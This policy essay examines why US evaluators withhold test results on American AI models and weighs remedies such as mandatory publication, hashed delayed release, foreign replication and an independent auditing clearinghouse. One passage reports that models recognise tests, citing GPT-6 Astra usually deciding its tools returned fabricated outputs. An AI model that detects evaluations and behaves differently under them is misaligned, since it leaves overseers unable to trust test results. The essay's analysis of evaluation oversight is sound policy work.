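The president's AI Action Plan explains the reports on Chinese models but not the lack of reports on American ones. Confidentiality is one possible reason, since CAISI tests American developers' models under agreements whose terms are largely secret. But UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and in 2026 it published separate evaluations of GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Unless CAISI accepted much stricter terms, the centre or the government above it more likely chose not to publish. The publication record can't show whether the reason is national security, politics or a shortage of staff.

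### When secrecy is justified

A working exploit, a method for getting around a safeguard or a detailed biological protocol can help an attacker as soon as it is public. Results from classified tests may also reveal what a government knows about weapons, or which weaknesses it hasn't yet repaired. Foreign spies can use a report that an unreleased model is unusually good at cyber-attacks to decide which weights to steal.

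Publishing also makes tests less useful, because later models may recognise them. Suspicious models already make UK AISI's results harder to interpret. In the institute's second experiment, GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tools had returned fabricated outputs.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, attack details and some results, but they rarely justify permanently hiding that a test took place, which model it covered, how long the evaluator had, or whether the developer asked for changes. Even the existence of a test may be commercially sensitive before a model is released, but usually not afterward.

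Secrecy also causes problems abroad. CEPA observes that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. An ally that receives only the conclusion of a secret test has to trust the American government, just as the public has to trust a developer.

### Ways to protect publication

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duty to publish | Officials quietly shelving a report | The government classifies the result or cancels the test |
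| Delayed or redacted release | Harm from dangerous details | The delay never ends, or the redactions hide embarrassment |
| Replication abroad | Errors, and suppression by one government | The second institute can't get the model |
| Funding and accreditation at arm's length | Evaluators depending on the companies they test | Developers opt out, or the government controls the new body |

Evaluators should have an automatic duty to publish their results, for example within 90 days of a model's release. A named official would have to justify each omission, and a legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance would read the full version. Other safety agencies already publish routinely. The US car safety regulator crashes vehicles into walls and shares the data, as ABC News notes. AI evaluators, however, often need the developer's permission to run a test. Developers might withdraw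 voluntary access if they knew every bad result would become public, so a duty to publish works best together with a legal right of access.

*Delayed release* needs protection against later editing. An institute can finish its report, add a random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish a dated hash of the file. When it releases the text months later, anyone can check it against the hash. If the institute hashes each section separately, it can hold back a dangerous one and still let readers check the rest. Hashing costs almost nothing, but it can't force the institute to release the report or show whether the text was changed before it was hashed.

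Governments already cooperate in ways that support replication. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a ten-member network of government bodies that publishes shared advice on testing. Its members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

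Joint testing is not replication, however, because two institutes that run one test together share its mistakes. Japan's separate work on GLM-5.2, by contrast, provided a check on CAISI's score. The second institute should receive the tasks and software but not the first institute's result. If each institute makes 300 independent runs and the true rate is about 60%, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 8 percentage points, so a larger gap needs an explanation.

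The US government can stop this kind of check on closed American models, but no single government can stop it on open-weight models. The US request to developers in September 2026 cut off UK AISI and would have cut off a second foreign institute just as easily. Institutes could reduce this risk by testing the same model version at the same time, before anyone knows whether the result will be awkward.

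The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to separate evaluators from the companies that pay for their work. Developers that opt in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would have less reason to please a developer, because the developer couldn't reward them with the next contract. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, also discussed CAISI's independence with the Associated Press.

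The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. A president who could pressure CAISI could also influence which auditors the clearinghouse accredits and where it sends them. Fixed terms for its leaders, published rules for accreditation and random assignment among qualified auditors would make interference harder to hide. Joining is optional, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or large customers required an audit.

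The January 2026 paper on frontier auditing by Brundage and colleagues addresses a different weakness. Its four levels of assurance reflect how much an audit could have detected, regardless of who paid for it. An auditor with secure funding but only black-box access would still reach a low level. State evaluators could use such a scale in their own reports and give the level next to the main finding, so that readers don't mistake a week of API testing for a full inspection.
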